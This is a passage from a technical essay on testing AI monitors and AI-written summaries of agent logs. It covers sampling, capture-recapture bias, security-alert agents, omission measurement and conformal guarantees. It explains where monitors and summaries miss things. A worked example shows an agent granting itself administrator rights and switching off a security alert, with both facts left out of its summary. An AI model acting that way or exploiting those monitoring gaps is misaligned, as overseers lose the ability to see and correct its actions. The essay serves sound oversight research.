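Finally, GovAI asks for the time between an action and its detection. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI case in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They also warn that flags could pile up. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff read 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. An overseer who needs to intervene should therefore set a deadline and count a relevant record as delivered only if it arrives by then.

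### Why agreement between two detectors overstates recall

OpenAI's main evidence from real use is that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. According to IT Brief UK, the company says the monitor also found incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. These results alone may not show that the monitor misses very little.

Biologists use similar reasoning to count fish in a lake, in a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If 20% of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 20% of the fish in the lake. The same calculation works for two detectors. Let a be the number of relevant cases that the monitor flagged, b the number that employees reported and m the number that both found. Then

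monitor's recall ≈ m / b

total relevant cases ≈ a × b / m

Since OpenAI's monitor flagged everything the employees reported, m equals b and the estimated recall is 100%.

The formulas assume that the monitor is just as likely to catch the cases employees report as the cases they don't. This fails if some cases are easier for everyone to spot. Suppose there are 1,000 relevant cases:

| | Obvious cases | Subtle cases | Total |
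|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Monitor flagged | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| Employees reported | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Both found | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The estimated recall is 30/30, or 100%, and the estimated total is 280. True recall is 28%. More reports wouldn't help if they were also of obvious cases. Even if employees reported all 100, the estimate would still be 100%. GovAI makes the same objection to OpenAI's claim. (The error can also go the other way. If employees mostly notice things that the monitor is bad at detecting, m/b will be too low.)

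A random sample avoids the problem, because subtle cases turn up in it in proportion to their numbers, provided that the readers recognise them.

### Security alerts, where a dismissal ends the review

In large organisations, software alerts security teams to possible intrusions into computer systems. Most alerts are harmless, and someone has to dismiss each one or escalate it to an analyst. A dismissed alert may get no further review. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents decide which alerts to escalate. They replayed four days of recorded activity and gave the agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs but could not see the correct answers.

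The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all using the same model. In the simplest, the agent made a few searches and then decided. In the others, it searched repeatedly, took a majority vote over several investigations or reviewed its own conclusions. All five missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the simplest missed the fewest.

The results also show how far real detectors can depart from the independence that capture–recapture assumes. On average, the five approaches missed 54% of the attack alerts. If their misses had been independent, all five would have shared at most about ten misses and at most about five catches. They actually shared 26 misses and 32 catches. An estimate based on their overlaps would probably have understated how many attacks all five missed.

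Many of the misses followed searches that returned nothing. One approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. The agents also didn't consistently investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although a wrong escalation wastes an analyst's time and a wrong dismissal may never be discovered. Asking an agent to check its own decision made the results less accurate. In one approach, this corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

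Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. One agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches.

This is a large improvement, but the 3.1% is probably optimistic because the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same 1,247 alerts they used to test it. The attack alerts were also very similar. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225, and only two alerts involved an intruder gaining higher privileges, so the result provides little evidence about rarer and more serious events.

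Attacks were unusually common in this test, so an elusion test would have easily found the missed ones. About 8% of the alerts that the simplest approach dismissed were attack-related, so a random sample of 50 would have contained about four. In practice, attacks are a tiny fraction of alerts. If one alert in 1,000 were attack-related and the agent still missed 40% of those, a sample of 300 dismissals would contain no attacks 89% of the time. The team would need a much larger sample to notice the missed attacks.

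### When the records keep arriving

A lawsuit has a fixed collection of documents, so a sample of the discards stays valid until the review ends. Agent records and alerts keep arriving, so a sample of them describes only the period it was drawn from. A new agent model may misbehave in new ways. A new monitor, prompt or filter may miss different things, and a new kind of work may produce records of a kind the monitor has never judged. Dubois and colleagues say a team must revalidate the whole scanner when it changes the underlying model. Charnock and colleagues warn that even an outside assessment of a company's monitoring can go out of date quickly, because the monitoring and the agents keep changing.

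Combining old and new samples can hide such a change. Suppose a team reads 100 random unflagged records a week for three weeks and finds nothing. The 300 draws limit the average share of relevant records to 1%. If the share was zero for two weeks and then rose to 2% when the company introduced a new agent model, the average is 0.67%. The limit is correct for those three weeks, but it doesn't limit the share in the coming week. The 100 draws from the third week had a 13% chance of missing the change.

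A team should therefore sample every week and restart its count after every important change. The schedule below uses the earlier example, now assuming that the monitor screens 100,000 agent records each week and leaves 99,000 unflagged.

| When | Random draws | Limit on the relevant share if all are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 75 unflagged records | 3.9% for that week |
| After four weeks without a change | The 300 unflagged records read so far | 1% on average |
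| After 13 weeks without a change | The 975 unflagged records read so far | 0.3% on average |
| In the first week after a change | 300 unflagged records instead of 75 | 1% under the new arrangement |
| Every week | 25 flagged records that a filter or reviewer closed | 11% for that week |

Each limit holds at 95% confidence if the team fixes the reporting dates in advance. A team that wants the option to stop in any week can use the betting test instead. With no relevant draws and a steady share, that test takes five weeks to rule out 1%.

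The 25 closed records can be the most informative part of the schedule, despite their small number. In the earlier example, the overseer wrongly closed 120 relevant records out of 820, so a sample of 25 would contain three or four of them. The 975 unflagged records would contain only about two relevant ones. Even if all 975 were harmless, the monitor could still be missing about 300 relevant records a week, as many as it delivers.

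Reading the 100 records in an ordinary week takes about 33 hours at 20 minutes each, which is most of one person's job. Records as long as a novel would take far longer. People can save time by reading only the agent's commands and their results, if that is enough to recognise what they are looking for. Sampling short passages instead of whole records helps less than it seems to, because relevant passages are rarer than relevant records. If one record in 100 contains a single relevant passage among 200, only one passage in 20,000 is relevant.

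Some teams change a prompt every week and would never get past the first row of the table. They could batch their changes monthly. When only the monitor or its prompt is changing, they can also run the new version on recent records before switching to it, and draw the 300 records from those it doesn't flag.

The team should also decide beforehand how many misses will trigger an investigation. Two or more relevant records among 300 unflagged ones would be a reasonable threshold. If 1% of all unflagged records are relevant, the team will reach that threshold about 80% of the time, and if 0.2% are, only about 12% of the time. Even a single miss is worth studying, because similar records may be easy to search for.

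## Measuring what a summary leaves out

The tests so far treat a record as one item that either reached the overseer or didn't, so they don't measure what is lost inside a summary. Anthropic's staff rated 98% of their monitoring summaries at least "mostly" complete, but people have to count facts to find out how many were missing, and which ones.

### Why the test has to start from the source

The usual way to check an AI summary is to look for support in the source for each sentence. This catches invented and distorted statements but misses omissions, so it measures only a kind of precision. A summary consisting of one true sentence scores 100%, however many important facts it leaves out. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) describes this pattern in summaries of patents. Several models, particularly those that wrote short summaries, scored high on accuracy and low on coverage because they left out key claims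 but invented nothing.

An omission test goes in the other direction:

1. Draw a random sample of records that the AI has summarised.
2. Split each record into single facts.
3. Judge salience, meaning whether each fact belongs in the summary, without looking at the summary.
4. Open the summary and judge coverage, meaning whether each salient fact appears in it.
5. Divide the number of salient facts covered by the number of salient facts. This is fact-level recall.

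The third step has to be done blind because someone who has just read a tidy summary may dismiss whatever it left out as minor.

Take the agent that spent six hours moving a database. Suppose the AI's summary reads: "The agent backed up the customer database and moved it to a new server, resolving a permissions error along the way. It copied all 1.2 million rows, deleted its temporary files and passed all 212 tests." The log contains ten facts:

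| Time | Fact | Salient | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent began moving the customer database to a new server | Yes | Yes |
| 09:10 | It made a backup | Yes | Yes |
| 09:40 | It installed two routine software updates | No | No |
| 11:05 | A permissions error stopped the copying | Yes | Yes |
| 11:20 | The agent gave its own account administrator rights to get past the error | Yes | No |
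| 12:30 | A security alert interrupted the copying three times | Yes | No |
| 12:50 | The agent switched off the alert | Yes | No |
| 14:40 | It finished copying all 1.2 million rows | Yes | Yes |
| 14:50 | It deleted its temporary files | No | Yes |
| 15:00 | All 212 tests passed | Yes | Yes |

Every statement in the summary is true, so the usual check gives 100%. But the summary covers only five of the eight salient facts, so recall is 62.5%.

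Recall depends on small decisions about how to split facts and whether to count partial coverage. If the reviewer treats the alert and its deactivation as one fact, recall is 5/7, or 71%. If "resolving a permissions error" counts as covering the administrator rights, recall is 6/8, or 75%. With both choices, it is 6/7, or 86%. A team therefore needs written rules for these decisions before it compares one month's recall with the next.

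Salience matters even more. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what the agents did in more than 5,000 real sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Nobody wants a report that lists every file an agent opened, so this 91% omission rate is hard to interpret until someone decides which actions mattered.

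One solution is to list the salient kinds of fact in advance. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) used an expert-written checklist of 26 items for lawsuit summaries, including the filing date and the remedies sought. They had 12 models summarise 100 cases and compared the results with summaries written by experts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 66.6% precision but only 55.3% recall, even though its prompt included the checklist. For ten of the 12 models, precision was at least ten points higher than recall. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The checklist also had gaps, since 78% of the expert summaries contained facts that fitted none of its items.

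### OmitEHR: learning salience from old summaries

Hospitals have years of expert-written summaries of the same kind of record. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, used them to teach a model what clinicians consider worth including. They collected the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, 2.9 million sentences in all, along with the account of each stay that a clinician had written for the discharge summary. A language model then compared every sentence in the notes with the clinician's account and gave it one of three labels:

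- 2 if the account states the same fact
- 1 if the sentence supports something in the account but adds a value, a time or a method that the account leaves out
- 0 if the sentence supports nothing in the account

The researchers trained a smaller model to predict, from the notes alone, which sentences would get a 1 or a 2. For each new AI summary, the model ranks all the sentences in the patient's notes and keeps the top 100. A language model then labels those 100 against the summary, using the same scale. Any sentence labelled 0 is a candidate omission. Checking one summary takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents.

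In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 stays. For each stay, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions from OmitEHR and ten more from a version in which a language model judged salience. They did not know which method had produced each candidate. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates (5.64 per summary) and 83 of the other version's (3.32 per summary). Both clinicians confirmed 71 of OmitEHR's candidates and 17 of the other version's.

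OmitEHR's advantage in judging salience itself is less certain. Lin and colleagues measured it with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen salient sentence above a randomly chosen non-salient one. Random ranking scores 0.5. OmitEHR scored 0.828 and the language model 0.806, but the labels used as correct answers also came from a language model. On 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled, the language model scored slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

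The clinicians' review shows that OmitEHR finds real omissions, but not what share of them it finds. To measure that, the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per stay. The method is bound to miss some omissions because it checks coverage only for the top 100 sentences, which contained, on average, only 52% of those labelled salient. Notes repeat themselves, though, so the top 100 may have included some of the facts in the unchecked sentences.

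OmitEHR can also miss a partly covered fact, because it counts only a score of 0 as an omission. In the incident log, the line about administrator rights adds a method to the summary's claim about the permissions error, so it would probably get a 1 and OmitEHR would not report it. In the study, 628 of the 2,500 sentences checked for coverage got a 1, and 624 got a 0.

OmitEHR also learns to treat a kind of fact as unimportant if clinicians routinely left it out, and it may not recognise new kinds of events. A similar model for AI agents may have nothing suitable to learn from, since few people wrote careful summaries of agent logs before AI systems began writing them.

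### COVERAGE-TRACE: changing one fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests coverage by replacing one fact in the source with a plausible alternative, keeping the summary unchanged, and measuring how much less likely the summary becomes. This method doesn't require asking a model to judge coverage.

This works because a language model assigns a probability to each token, given what came before it. For a source X and a summary S with T tokens s₁ to s_T, the average log-likelihood is

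ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ (t = 1 to T) log p(s_t | X, s₁, …, s_(t−1))

If X′ is the source with the fact replaced, the score is the fall in likelihood:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

In one example, the researchers take a source in which nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well and change the figure to two thirds. A summary that repeats "nearly three quarters" fits the changed source badly, so Δ is large. A summary that uses "a large share" fits both versions about equally well, so Δ is small, which suggests that it left out the figure. The researchers average Δ over up to three replacements, in case one is unusual.

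They tested the method on 80 matched pairs of summaries from a collection of meeting transcripts. In each pair, one summary contained the target fact, and the other was identical except that the fact was missing or vaguer. Across four open-weight models, AUROC was between 0.764 and 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only compared texts. When the researchers used replacements meant for a different pair, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the result depends on changing the right fact.

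The measure also depends on wording. Changing "simple" to "straightforward" can make a summary less likely without changing its meaning. After the researchers subtracted the average effect of such rewording, AUROC was only 0.591 to 0.624 on the 76 pairs where they could do this. A summary that states a fact in its own words could therefore appear to omit that fact.

The test was also easier than an overseer's task, because the researchers cut each source to 3,500 characters, less than two pages, and many agent records are far longer. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which not every provider reveals. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so COVERAGE-TRACE could test whether the database summary depends on the agent having switched off the alert only if someone thought to ask about it.

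### What expert reviewers have found

Most studies in which experts look for omissions come from medicine. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise the doctor's note from each of 100 randomly chosen emergency visits. The notes were typically about 800 words long and the summaries 235. Two emergency doctors reviewed each summary and settled their disagreements. They found that 47% of the summaries left out relevant information, 42% contained something that was not in the note, and only 10% contained inaccuracies.

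*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten doctors on 147 summaries of patients' charts. Of these comments, 46 were about missing information and five were about invented or wrong information. The doctors commented only on what they noticed, so the true number of omissions is probably higher.

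Both studies used GPT-4 models from 2023, but newer systems still leave things out. In the OmitEHR study, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 Gemini 2.5 Pro summaries. This can't be compared directly with the 47%, because the OmitEHR clinicians were reviewing a list of suspected omissions. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital without knowing which were AI-generated. The median completeness score was 4.5 out of 5 for the AI summaries and 5 for the doctors'. Correctness scores were about the same.

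An AI's omission rate is easier to interpret next to the rate for the people whose work it replaced, because people leave things out as well. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that clinicians preferred the AI's summary in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it had not omitted important information.

The largest of these studies also shows how much a measured error rate depends on the reviewers' instructions. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial products had written about 142 medical consultations. One AI model proposed possible errors, two models from different developers tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. By this strict standard, 15.4% of notes had an omission. One of the reviewing models then rechecked 1,295 of the possible errors, of all kinds, with the same evidence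 but a more lenient instruction. It had confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject anything it could defensibly reject, and it confirmed 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

Two doctors checked samples from the strict review. They upheld nearly all the errors it had accepted, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected ones they saw to be genuine, so the strict count is probably too low.

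Rates can also differ because researchers use different denominators. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors found omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in consultation transcripts. At that rate, a 100-sentence transcript has three or four omissions, so 3.45% of sentences isn't necessarily better than 47% of summaries.

### Whether an AI judge notices what is missing

Teams often ask another language model whether a summary is complete. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works using 495 pairs of notes on medical consultations. Each pair consisted of a sound note and a copy with one flaw. The researchers removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

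Eight versions of an AI judge were tested, with different instructions, scoring scales and numbers of votes. When the flaw was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the flawed copy below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time, counting a tie as half. For omissions, the range was only 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Asking the judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes of every kind, including sound ones. The most sensitive version flagged 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the sound ones.

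Fox and colleagues explain that an added statement gives the judge something to look up in the transcript, while an omission doesn't. Other tests have had similar results. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), AI judges tried to identify which medical answers clinicians had classified as complete and which as incomplete. Their AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on one set of answers and from 0.50 to 0.66 on another.

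The judges did better when they had to follow the procedure at the start of this section. In one version, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another step grades how serious each one is, and a judge checks whether the note contains each fact. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A model that was told in a single prompt to list and check the facts itself, and was allowed to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

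Averaging the verdicts would have lost most of this gain, because the fact lists had about 38 entries and one missing fact hardly changed the average. On a smaller set of notes, average coverage was 95.3% for sound notes and 92.9% for those with an omission. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact was missing caught 20.6% of the omissions in that set, while a cutoff on the average caught only 7.6% with the same number of false alarms.

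The plain judges ran without extra reasoning, so their results may understate how well they can do. With a large reasoning budget, one of them improved from 57% to 67% on omissions. But even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes, so a summary may still be incomplete when an AI judge finds it complete. A team that uses an AI judge should have it check one fact at a time, and people should label a random sample of the same facts to measure its errors.

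### Why 1,000 facts are not 1,000 independent draws

If a team draws 50 summaries at random and checks 20 salient facts for each, it has checked 1,000 facts. The binomial formulas from the earlier sections would give far too narrow a range, because they assume independent draws, and facts from the same record tend to be kept or left out together. The AI system that Kahl and colleagues studied could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, so it sometimes had to skip whole notes, losing every fact in them. In the census by Fox and colleagues, all 53 findings of a diagnosis missing from a note came from the same product.

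Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two facts from the same summary are no more likely to share a fate than two facts from different summaries, and 1 if each summary covers either all of its facts or none. With m facts per summary, the variance of the recall estimate is larger than it would be for independent facts by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

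If ρ is 0.2, the design effect for 20 facts per summary is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. The 1,000 facts give about as much information as 1,000 / 4.8, or about 208, independent ones. If estimated recall is 80%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if all 1,000 facts were independent.

It helps to spread the same number of facts over more summaries. The next table keeps ρ at 0.2:

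| Summaries | Facts checked in each | Design effect | Worth this many independent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 4.8 | 208 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 | 556 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

However many facts a team checked in 50 summaries, they would give no more information than 250 independent facts. But adding another record takes time, because a reviewer has to understand it before judging whether even one of its facts is salient. A team that has already read a long record might as well check all its facts.

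Because nobody knows ρ in advance, a team can resample its summaries instead of estimating ρ. The team draws 50 summaries at random from its own 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates recall from all the facts in the summaries drawn. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives a range that allows for the correlation. Fox and colleagues resampled whole consultations in this way. Treating their 5,898 possible errors as independent would have given a 95% range of 9.7% to 11.3% for the share confirmed. Resampling gave 8.9% to 12.1%, which is twice as wide. That implies a design effect of about four, so the 5,898 possible errors gave about as much information as 1,400 independent ones.

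Summaries from the same source can also have similar omission rates. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a correlation of 0.082 between the omission rates of coding sessions in the same software project. With about 25 sessions per project, even this small correlation produces a design effect of about three, so their 5,115 sessions provided only as much information as about 1,700 independent ones. An oversight team that samples 50 summaries should not take them all from one agent or one week.

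### Average recall and the share of summaries with an omission

If a team checks 50 summaries for a total of 1,000 facts and finds 950 of them covered, average recall is 95%. The 50 missing facts could be spread evenly, so that every summary omits one, or they could all come from three summaries, with the other 47 complete. If facts went missing independently, about 64% of the summaries would lack at least one.

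An overseer who uses a summary to decide whether to keep an agent running needs to know how often summaries leave out something that would change that decision. The share of summaries with at least one serious omission measures this better than average recall, which counts a missing backup and a disabled alert equally. The team has to define "serious" before it looks at the results. Average recall is still useful for comparing two summarisers, or for noticing that one has got worse.

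This share is also easier to put a limit on. Each summary either has a serious omission or doesn't, so if the team draws summaries at random, the exact bounds for discarded documents apply without any design effect. If reviewers find no serious omission in 50 summaries, up to 5.8% of all summaries could still have one, at 95% confidence. To lower the limit to 1%, they would again need 299 summaries with no serious omission, however many facts they check in each.

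The measured omission rate depends heavily on how serious an omission must be to count. Of the 100 GPT-4 summaries that Williams and colleagues studied, 47 left out something relevant. An emergency doctor rated the potential harm of each error and judged that only two omissions, in separate summaries, could lead to permanent harm. One summary didn't mention that staff had activated the hospital's stroke protocol, and the other left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye. With two such summaries in a sample of 100, the true share could be as high as 6.2%.

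## Summaries built to keep a set share of important content

An omission test measures what a summariser left out after the summaries are written. A team can instead decide beforehand what share of the important content a summary should keep, and use labelled examples to set the summariser to aim for that share.

The main tool for this is conformal prediction, a statistical technique that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed over several decades. It puts limits on how often a model's output will be wrong. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data.

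The method relies on a fact about rankings. Suppose people measure something in 99 documents and in one new document from the same source, then rank the 100 measurements from lowest to highest. If nothing sets the new document apart, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 10% chance of landing among the lowest ten. The only condition is exchangeability, which means that the order in which the documents arrived carries no information. Random draws from a single collection meet this condition.

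### Setting the threshold

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, turn this into a method they call Conformal Importance Summarization. The summary consists of sentences copied from the source. The team chooses β, the share of important sentences that a summary should keep, and α, the share of summaries that may fall short of β. It then sets a threshold:

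1. A language model gives every sentence in a document an importance score from 0 to 1. A summary keeps the sentences that score at or above the threshold.
2. People mark the important sentences in n calibration documents.
3. For each calibration document, the team finds the highest threshold that would still have kept a share β of the marked sentences.
4. It ranks these n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in place α(n + 1), rounded down.
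5. It uses that threshold for every new document.

The log of the database move has eight salient facts. If each fact is one sentence and the model scores them 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, then with β at 0.8 the summary has to keep at least seven, because six would be only 75%. The highest threshold that keeps seven is 0.4.

Now suppose the team has 99 labelled logs and sets α to 0.1. The place is 0.1 × 100, so it picks the tenth-lowest threshold, say 0.25. A new log's summary falls short only if that log would have needed a threshold below 0.25, which would put it among the lowest ten of 100. The chance of that is 10%. In general,

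P(recall ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α

where recall is counted in important sentences. Kuwahara and colleagues also prove that this probability is below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the method is hardly more cautious than it needs to be.

The guarantee holds however bad the scores are. If the model gives important sentences low scores, the threshold drops and the summaries get longer.

The probability is also an average over possible calibration samples, but a team usually calibrates only once. With 99 documents and α at 0.1, about 6% of teams would get a threshold that works for fewer than 85% of future documents. To be 95% confident that the threshold works for at least 90%, a team would need to pick the fifth-lowest threshold instead of the tenth-lowest.

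### What the guarantee costs in length

Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method on five collections, one of them in two versions, with 100 calibration documents each time. The last column below shows how much of each document the summaries left out when β was 0.8, α was 0.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the sentences.

| Collection | Average sentences per document | Share marked important | Share removed |
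|---|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 46 | 10% | 37% |
| Chinese customer-service chats | 26 | 27% | 49% |
| News articles | 31 | 10% | 26% |
| Scientific papers, selected sections | 41 | 6% | 41% |
| Scientific papers, full text | 216 | 1.4% | 47% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 6 | 81% | 14% |

The guarantee held on average across repeated random splits of the earnings calls. When the researchers aimed for 80% of summaries to meet the recall target, 80% did, and when they aimed for 95%, 95% did. Results for a single split typically varied by four percentage points at 80% and two at 95%. With only 25 calibration documents, the average still matched the intended share, but the variation at 80% doubled to eight points.

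The summaries are long, though. An average earnings call has 46 sentences, about five of them important, and its summary keeps about 29. The summaries are this long because all documents share one score threshold, set low enough to keep enough important sentences even in nearly the worst-scored documents. A few calls in which the model gave an important sentence a score near zero can lengthen the summaries of all the others.

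Better scores are the obvious remedy. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, average the scores from four prompts to the same model. The system selects two labelled examples for each prompt, using a different method each time. Averaging helps if the prompts lead to different mistakes. Suppose two important sentences score 0.2 and 0.8 with one prompt, and 0.8 and 0.2 with another. Keeping both sentences would require a threshold of 0.2 with either prompt alone, but the average allows a threshold of 0.5.

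They tested this on seven collections, some of which involve finding the sentences that answer a question or bear on a contract term. The share of outputs that met the recall target stayed within one percentage point of the intended share. With α at 0.2, the averaged scores removed more text than a detailed hand-written prompt on all seven. The share of text removed rose most for summaries of Wikipedia articles, from 23% to 77%. For earnings calls it rose only from 27% to 36%, about what Kuwahara and colleagues had achieved with a single prompt to a larger model.

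Stricter targets are expensive. The next table shows the share of text removed with the averaged scores, keeping β at 0.8.

| Collection | α = 0.20 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 94.0% | 60.6% | 33.5% |
| Passages for answering questions | 86.8% | 76.0% | 65.7% |
| Clinical trial reports | 80.3% | 61.1% | 16.8% |
| Wikipedia articles | 76.8% | 53.6% | 44.5% |
| Earnings calls | 35.5% | 15.3% | 7.5% |

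At the strictest setting, the summary of an earnings call contains more than 92% of the call, so it saves an overseer little reading. Even then, one summary in 20 may keep less than 80% of the important sentences.

### How a rare kind of record can fail every time

The guarantee covers the average over all documents, not each document or each kind of document. Suppose 5% of an overseer's agent records involve a security incident, and the model gives low scores to the sentences that matter in them because they look like routine technical detail. Of 100 records, the five incidents would then need the five lowest thresholds. The team picks the tenth-lowest, which is too high for all five. Over 1,000 new records, the result would be roughly this:

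| | Routine | Incident | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Summaries that keep at least 80% of the important sentences | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Share that meet the target | 95% | 0% | 90% |

As the team had promised, 90% of the summaries kept the set share of important content, but every incident summary fell short. A larger calibration set wouldn't help, because the incident summaries would still rank in the lowest 5%.

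If a group makes up a share p of the records, its failure rate can be as high as α/p. Here that bound is 0.1/0.05 = 2, which is above 100%, so the guarantee doesn't limit the failure rate for incidents. To hold that rate to 10%, the team could lower α to 0.005. This would require at least 199 calibration records. With exactly 199, the team would have to use the lowest threshold among them, so the summaries would probably leave out very little.

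A less demanding remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which Huang and colleagues mention as Mondrian conformal prediction. Incidents get their own, lower threshold, and routine summaries can stay short. With α at 0.1, the team needs at least nine labelled incidents. With only nine, there is a 13% chance that fewer than 80% of future incident summaries will meet the target. If the team labels random records, it will need about 180 to find nine incidents and about 2,000 to find 99. It could use archived incidents instead, but only if future ones resemble them.

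The team also has to know which group a record belongs to before summarising it. The team can group records by something visible, such as whether the agent changed any permissions, but not by whether the agent did something wrong, since that is what the overseer is trying to find out.

Grouping documents, however finely, cannot produce a guarantee for each document. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, cite proofs that such a guarantee is impossible if the data may follow any continuous distribution. A team can get closer to one only by assuming more about its records.

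The average holds only while new records resemble the calibration set. A new agent model can produce records that differ from that set, so the team has to recalibrate after any change that would also require it to revalidate a monitor.

### Summaries in the AI's own words

Most AI summaries paraphrase, but the guarantee applies only to copied sentences. Kuwahara and colleagues asked a model directly for summaries that kept a given share of the important information, and gave it ten labelled examples. They wanted 80% of the summaries to reach that share, but only 55% to 70% did. When the model rewrote sentences that the conformal method had already selected, far more summaries reached the share at about the same length, though fewer than before rewriting. These figures are approximate because the model that wrote the summaries also judged whether they still covered each important sentence.

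*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the paraphrased summary unchanged and shows the reader source sentences that it probably omitted. A model scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to have missed it, and CARE displays the sentences that pass a threshold on both scores. It has to calibrate the two thresholds together. When the researchers calibrated only the importance threshold and then added the omission threshold, the average share of omissions that CARE failed to display rose to between 19% and 50%, above the 15% target.

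CARE calibrates its two thresholds together by testing pairs of values in a fixed order, starting with the most permissive and stopping at the first failure. Of the pairs that passed, it uses the one that displays the fewest sentences. This gives 95% confidence that the average share of omissions it fails to display is at most 15%. It needs at least 19 calibration documents, because 0.85^19 is just under 5%.

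In tests on five medical and scientific collections, CARE failed to display an average of 2% to 10% of omissions. It displayed 26% of the source sentences for short radiology reports, 29% for doctor–patient conversations, and 62% to 72% for the three collections of long documents. A set of notes from one hospital stay averaged 358 sentences, so a clinician would have to read 236 of them as well as the summary. Even so, CARE left at least one omission undisplayed in 94% of those stays, and in 63% and 56% of the documents in the other two long collections. As with average recall, the average miss rate can be low despite this because each long document has many omissions.

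CARE may still be useful to reviewers. In a small trial, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE. Without it, they found 50% of the omissions. With it, 79% were either displayed by CARE or found by the clinician, and the reviews took no longer. But the clinicians themselves marked only 60% of the omissions when they had CARE, which was not a statistically significant increase from 50%. CARE displayed 57% of the omissions in these reviews, compared with about 89% in the main tests on the same two collections.

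### Whose labels the guarantee is about

In all these guarantees, "important" means whatever the calibration labels marked as important. Only two of the five collections that Kuwahara and colleagues used came with labels for individual sentences. For the news articles and scientific papers, an algorithm marked the sentences that best matched an existing summary, and GPT-4o mini chose the labels for the medical conversations. The researchers concede that neither method would fully match an expert's preferences.

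Whether a system meets its target can depend on who labels the important content. Bedi and colleagues calibrated CARE on labels from GPT-5, then had two clinicians label 15 of the doctor–patient conversations. In those conversations, CARE missed an average of 3.3% of omissions by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the 15% target. Fifteen conversations are too few to establish the true rate.

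An oversight team should label the calibration records itself, with the overseer's decision in mind. If the people who label the records think a disabled alert is unimportant, the system can leave it out of every summary and still meet its target. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that different readers can calibrate the same system on their own labels, so a security team and a project manager could each have a threshold that suits them.

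### Keeping the decisive step in an agent's record

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to records of AI agents that failed at a task. The researchers aim to cut each record down to a continuous stretch that still contains the decisive error, the earliest mistake from which the agents could not recover. People had marked that step in 184 real records, and the researchers used some for calibration and the rest for testing.

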